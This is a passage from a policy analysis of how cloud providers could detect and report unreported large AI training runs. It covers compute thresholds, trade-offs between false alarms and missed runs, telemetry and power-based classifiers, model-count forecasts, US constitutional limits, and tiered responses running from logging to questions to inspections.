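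A shared record would need at least the customer, the start and end of each workload, the number and type of chips, and the data exchanged. Seferis and Fist propose using customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. That works only if every provider gives the same customer the same identifier, because otherwise nobody could match a customer's workloads across providers.

The identifier must also refer to whoever ultimately controls the account. Egan and Heim warn that shell companies could conceal the owner. Banks address this with "enhanced due diligence" on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could do the same because few of their customers would be large enough to need it. That was reasonable for customers near 10^26 operations, but many more companies rent the roughly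 900 H100s needed to reach R.

Privacy law makes a single international record harder to create. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the US. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the country where the customer is based, if that government agreed to share some of the information. Each government would then have its own record, and a company with subsidiaries in two countries would appear as a smaller customer in each country's record unless the governments compared the two.

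The US export rule of November 2026 already requires a limited form of aggregation. It uses almost no labels, because it counts the capacity available to a customer regardless of how most customers use it. In this respect it resembles the first step of the simpler procedure above.

According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the "linked" data centres that count together under the rule include sites with only a digital connection, if they balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. This test has a similar purpose to D but sets no numerical threshold, so operators will have to judge how much data must be shared for two sites to count as one.

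The rule's ownership checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the limit through restructurings or spin-offs, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Capacity that a company obtains through an intermediary also counts toward the limit.

These provisions show what an aggregation rule can look like in law, but they are only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well operators can trace owners. They also do not apply to data centres inside the United States, and they add up capacity only within one data centre or a linked group, so unrelated operators do not have to compare customer lists.

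## False alarms and missed training runs

A workload only has to reach one threshold to end up on a provider's list, so the detection rule will flag many customers who have nothing to report. It will also miss some training runs that should be reported. Lowering a threshold reduces missed runs but increases false alarms.

A false alarm is a flag on a workload that isn't part of an unreported training run above the legal limit. A missed run is an unreported run above the limit that nobody flags. To avoid both errors, a provider has to find out whether a customer is training a model, whether the run is large enough for the law to apply, and whether the developer has already reported it. Most training is lawful and small, so even a perfect training detector would raise a false alarm for nearly every university group that fine-tunes a model, unless the provider also checked the size of the job.

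### Weighing the two errors

Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a workload belongs to an unreported run. Flagging it wastes effort with probability 1 − *p*, and ignoring it lets a run through with probability *p*. Flagging is cheaper on average when *p* × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm), which gives the rule

flag if *p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

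A regulator and a provider can apply this rule to the same evidence and disagree about what to flag. Suppose a false alarm costs the regulator $20,000 in staff time, and it values the harm from a missed run at $20 million. The regulator should then flag any workload with more than a 0.1% chance of being such a run, which means it would accept almost a thousand false alarms to catch one real run.

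A false alarm can also drive a customer away. A customer renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $5 an hour each pays about $44 million. If the chance of losing that customer is 1%, a false alarm costs the provider about $460,000 on average, including staff time. If missing a training run would mean a $1 million fine, the provider should flag a workload only when the probability that it is a training run is above roughly 32%.

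No reporting law for AI models currently fines a cloud provider for failing to notice a customer's training run. Without a fine, a miss costs the provider little, so its alarm level moves towards 100%. A fine of $10 million would lower that level to about 4%. Lawmakers can therefore use fines to influence how hard providers look for hidden runs, without setting a technical threshold.

Rahman and Tajdari expect the same disagreement. Their classifier, which sorts workloads into types, outputs the probability that a workload is training, and they suggest that a regulator would set the alarm at a lower probability than a provider would. However, the rule above requires the probability that the workload is an unreported training run over the limit, which is usually much lower.

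### How well classifiers recognise training

Rahman and Tajdari's June 2026 study is the most extensive test so far of whether chip readings can reveal training. They recorded nine signals once per second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Nvidia chips report these anyway, so collecting them doesn't slow the customer's work. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were disguised.

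The classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows with training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari left one type of disguise at a time out of its training data and measured how much of that type it caught. They repeated this over five rounds, adding new disguises in each. In the first four rounds, the classifier detected between 59% and 100% of the unfamiliar disguised workloads. In the last, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it detected between 43% and 87%.

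Disguised training was much easier to detect when it ran on several chips at once, with a detection rate of 99.6% or more. This is encouraging because any reportable run needs many chips, but the largest test used only eight, so the result may not hold for thousands of chips in hundreds of servers. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain at that scale because the comparison group contained no simulation spread across a large cluster.

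An organisation that owns its chips could falsify these readings, so some researchers have turned to measurements that an outsider can take. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often detection from power use raises false alarms. Three studies have since tried to measure this rate or closely related error rates.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. When they tested the classifier on each method after leaving that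 method out of its training data, it detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three methods and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. An additional rule aimed at the fourth method raised its detection to at least 98%, but added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to calibrate the rule.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% for the four models whose speeds Gargiulo and Kulp list, so a developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same amount of training. A provider that follows Seferis and Fist counts theoretical operations, so those extra hours would make the workload more likely to cross C or R.

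*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for detecting training from the simulated power use of a whole data centre. The method tracks the rhythm of training steps as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a power meter that takes at least two readings per second.

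The November study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), used a program that learned what the operator's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, using a language model with just 168 million parameters. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It falsely flagged 0.6% of windows in which the model was generating text and 0.1% of idle windows.

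This approach would be hard to use across a general cloud service, because customers keep changing what they run. When Kimpson left one declared type of work out of the reference recordings, the program flagged all of it. The approach seems better suited to an inference service that runs the same model on 1,000 chips for months. Such a service always exceeds R, but if its activity kept matching its declared work, the provider would have a reason to stop asking about it. The provider would still have to supervise the reference recording and occasionally check that the monitor reacts to known training, because a bad reference can also make the monitor miss training without any warning.

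### Why most alarms would be false

An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms if hidden runs are rare. Suppose a provider had 10,000 jobs that involved no training and 20 hidden runs that a developer should have reported, and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole jobs. The classifier would flag 3.06% of the 10,000 jobs, or about 306, and all or nearly all of the 20 hidden runs. Only about 6% of its roughly 326 flags would be correct.

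Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of the windows their classifier labelled as training actually contained training. This figure differs from the one in the example because the mix of workloads is different. Their error rates imply that more than half of the windows in their test contained training, whereas only one job in 500 in the example is a hidden run.

A probability of 6% is far above the regulator's alarm level of 0.1% but far below the provider's 32%. Under the invented costs, the regulator would want all 326 cases investigated, and the provider would want to ignore them.

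The example also leaves out lawful training. Suppose the provider has another 2,000 jobs in which customers train small models. The classifier will correctly recognise nearly all of them as training, and each of those detections will be a false alarm. The provider should therefore check size before using a classifier. The table assumes that all of the hidden runs and one in 50 of the lawful jobs exceed the size thresholds.

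| Kind of job | Number | Flagged by the classifier alone | Above the size thresholds | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10,000 | 306 | 200 | 6 |
| Lawful small training | 2,000 | 1,978 | 40 | 40 |
| Hidden reportable runs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | | 0.9% | | 30% |

Most of the false alarms that remain after both checks are fairly large, lawful training runs. A better classifier would not remove them, since the current one already correctly identifies them as training. The provider would have to measure each run's compute more carefully or ask whether the developer had already reported it.

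### Letting evidence build up

A provider should not classify a whole job from a single 30-second window. An hour has 120 windows. If each had an independent 3.06% chance of a false alarm, about 98% of non-training jobs would set off at least one within an hour.

Counting flagged windows over an hour works much better. At the same rates, an hour of ordinary work would produce about four. The lowest detection rate in Rahman and Tajdari's test of unfamiliar disguises was 43%, and an hour of training detected at that rate would produce about 52. Setting the alarm at 20 flagged windows per hour would separate the two almost perfectly.

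In practice, errors in neighbouring windows are correlated. If a simulation resembles training, the classifier may get every window wrong, and a week of observation would only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. A disguise that works in one window may well work in the next. Longer observation reduces random errors, but a provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as traffic between servers, to correct consistent ones.

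Kimpson and colleagues tested more directly whether longer observation improves detection. In their simulation, the most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model while using the disguise.

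Kimpson used a simple form of the same idea, raising an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. That monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a provider that monitored 1,000 chips separately would get more than 100 false alarms an hour. The chip was also idle for most of those 8.8 hours. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, which produced no false alarms but was too short to rule out a rate of up to six an hour.

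A provider can usually wait a day for an answer, because a day is about 1% of a 90-day run. For detecting reportable training, a method that takes a day and makes few errors is much more useful than one that takes five seconds and makes many.

### How many lawful runs would the thresholds flag?

A provider's workload also depends on how many developers train large models lawfully. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this by estimating the total compute available for AI, the share used for training, and how developers divide that share between large and small models. It bases the last step on models released between 2017 and 2023. The table gives its median forecasts for the total number of released models, with 90% ranges.

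| Training compute | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The median forecast is for 32 new models above 10^25 operations in 2026, so setting C at 10^25 would flag a new lawful model about every 11 days across all providers. About 17 of the 32 would also exceed the US limit of 10^26.

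Kumar and Manning do not forecast the number of models above 10^24, but older counts allow a rough estimate. Their data for the end of 2023 include 19 models above 10^24 and four above 10^25, a ratio of almost five. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025, and Epoch AI had found roughly 30 above 10^25 by that April, which suggests a ratio nearer two or three. If the true ratio is between two and five, developers released about 64 to 160 models above 10^24 in 2026. A C of 10^24 would then flag one to three lawful models a week worldwide, which a small team could review.

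The evidence from 2026 fits the forecast but is too limited to confirm it, because the leading US companies disclose little. If the largest run has reached around 4 × 10^27 operations, as Epoch AI's growth rate suggests, at least one model should be above 10^27. The forecast was for two such models by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five. For the end of 2024, the year before its publication, the forecasting model estimated 23 AI models above 10^25 operations, close to Epoch AI's count of 24.

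The true number of flags would be higher. The forecast relies on a database of notable models, so it omits many smaller models and those that companies keep for internal use. A provider would also flag failed runs and large experiments. Most importantly, Kumar and Manning assume that 60% of AI computation in 2026 goes to work other than training released models, mainly inference and research. Much of that work runs on clusters above R, so the throughput threshold probably causes more false alarms than the total compute threshold. Nobody has published a count of such workloads.

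A regulator could keep the number of flagged models steady by setting the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with little change up to 2028. But if the largest run in 2026 used 4 × 10^27 operations, a threshold at one tenth of that would be 4 × 10^26, four times the US limit, and the regulator would miss some of the runs the law covers.

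### Privacy and the US Constitution

Even a correct flag reveals information about a customer. A competitor may be able to infer from the size and timing of a training run when a new model is coming, and some cloud providers develop their own models. A customer flagged by mistake loses the same privacy despite having had nothing to report.

Rahman and Tajdari reply that their nine signals show only the physical effects of computation, not the customer's data, code or model weights. That is a good answer for readings taken once per second, but not for every physical measurement. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that earlier researchers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A provider that records electrical current millions of times per second may therefore collect more than it needs. It could reduce the risk by keeping only the classifier's result and deleting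 the recording. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that accuracy fell only from about 97% to 95% when they sampled 256 times less often.

In the United States, a monitoring law would also face constitutional objections. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, discusses two of them.

The first comes from the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can normally examine its own systems, but courts may treat it as an agent of the government if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Federal law, for example, requires online platforms to report images of child sexual abuse they find, but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have held that companies that choose to search are not government agents. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have been safe for a similar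 reason, because it required providers to report training they knew about. A law that ordered providers to look for hidden training would be easier to challenge.

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, but distinguished them from the content of the calls. Lu concludes that records of how much computing power a customer bought and used would probably also be unprotected, while encrypted data would probably remain protected.

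On this reasoning, C and R are fairly safe legally because they come from billing records. Traffic volumes for B and D seem closer to dialled numbers than to conversations. Detailed chip readings are harder to classify. A government lawyer could argue that they reveal no content, but the Supreme Court held in 2001 that police conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house. Lu notes that this decision depended mainly on the special protection of the home, so it may not help a company that rents servers. No court has settled how these principles apply to compute monitoring.

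An automated flag doesn't necessarily entitle an official to open the customer's files. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the government needs a warrant to view a file that a company's software flagged but no employee looked at. A regulator could avoid the question by getting the customer's consent or a warrant before examining any code or data. Providers can't count on their terms of service for consent, because courts disagree about whether customers give up their rights by accepting such terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise to limit their own access to customer data.

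Lu's second objection comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Courts usually allow it to require factual, uncontroversial statements from businesses if the burden is reasonable. A report of how many chips a customer used and for how long should qualify. A requirement that providers judge whether a model might help with cyberattacks is more doubtful, because it calls for an opinion about the model's purpose and abilities. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that decrypts customer data would probably be unconstitutional.

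These arguments favour numerical thresholds over vague duties to report dangerous models. They also suggest that a provider should report what it measured, for example that a workload used 1,200 chips and exchanged 200 TB, and leave the regulator to judge whether the workload was probably training.

### Runs that the provider misses

Error rates measured on ordinary workloads don't reliably predict how many hidden runs a provider would miss, because developers hiding a run can adapt to the monitoring. If the classifier found 43% of the 20 hidden runs in the earlier example instead of 98.9%, the provider would miss about 11. It would also miss training that never reached the classifier, such as a run split across many small sites, each below the size thresholds.

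Game theory suits this problem because it assumes that each side adapts to the other. Moon and colleagues used it in a 2025 study for RAND, a US research organisation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they examined signals besides the number of operations. One is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which is unusually high in AI work. This could help a provider rule out some simulations and rendering jobs, but it would be less useful for distinguishing training from inference, since both use the same arithmetic.

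The RAND study also notes that customer identity checks don't depend on a compute threshold, because they are useful for showing who the user is and what they intend to do. This makes them a useful complement to C and R, since they can still show who controls an account when a customer stays just below a known numerical threshold.

Random checks would also make it harder for developers to avoid detection by staying below a threshold. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations into 101 pieces, each just below C. If providers randomly checked 1% of workloads of that size, there would be a 64% chance that they checked at least one piece. If they checked 5%, the chance would be over 99%. These figures assume that a check reveals what the workload is, and that the checks are independent. Almost all checks would be on innocent customers, so they would need to be quick and limited.

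Whether a higher chance of detection deters anyone depends on the penalty. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $350 million. Improving detection from 43% to 99% would raise the expected fine by up to $560,000, or less than 0.2% of the cost of the run. But New York mainly requires developers to publish documents, so they save little by hiding. A developer who hides a run anyway probably has a stronger motive than avoiding paperwork, and a fine of this size is unlikely to deter it.

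### Logging, questions and inspections

A provider can respond to a workload in steps, with options between ignoring it and inspecting it. The cost rule sets a separate alarm level for each step, because a less costly response is worth making on weaker evidence.

| Response | Possible trigger | Information used | Effect on an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | A workload passes 10^23 theoretical operations | Billing records and traffic volumes | Hardly any |
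| Question to the customer | Linked workloads reach R, or their total passes C | The customer's explanation, compared with traffic and official filings | A few hours of work |
| Inspection | The explanation doesn't fit, and readings over a day or more suggest training | Training logs, code, or proof from a protected area of the chip | Exposure of confidential information and possible delay |

Logging should cover workloads well below C, because the provider may discover only later that several of them belong together. Heim and Egan's comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, gives another reason to monitor use below a threshold. A country could rent foreign chips for many small tasks to free its own chips for training. The total might look suspicious even though no single rented job would.

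Asking a customer a question costs little enough to be justified on weak evidence. If it costs the provider $2,000 and a missed run costs $1 million, the alarm level is 0.2%, assuming the question would expose a hidden run. If it worked only half the time, the level would be 0.4%. The 6% probability in the base-rate example is well above both levels, so the provider should ask all 326 customers, even though inspecting them would not yet be worthwhile.

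Questioning flagged customers before inspecting them can save a lot of staff time. Suppose a question takes four hours to handle and an inspection takes 100. Inspecting all 326 flagged customers would take 32,600 hours. Asking all of them first, and then inspecting the one in ten whose answers raised doubts, would take about 4,600. These hours are guesses, but skipping the question would make sense only if inspections were very quick.

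In the EU, a regulator could settle some cases by checking developers' notifications to the Commission, without contacting the customer. New York's disclosure statements do not list training runs, so a provider there would still have to ask the customer about the job.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are using nuclear material as they have declared. An anomaly starts an investigation, but it isn't a finding that the country broke the rules. A cloud customer that triggers an alarm may have changed its software, made a mistake in its declaration or started a new kind of lawful work.

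Questioning a customer who is hiding something warns them, so the provider should first save the customer's usage and traffic records, and should set a short deadline for the answer. The 30 days that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal allowed for replies would be too long for a cluster at the old limit of 10^20 OP/s, which can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.
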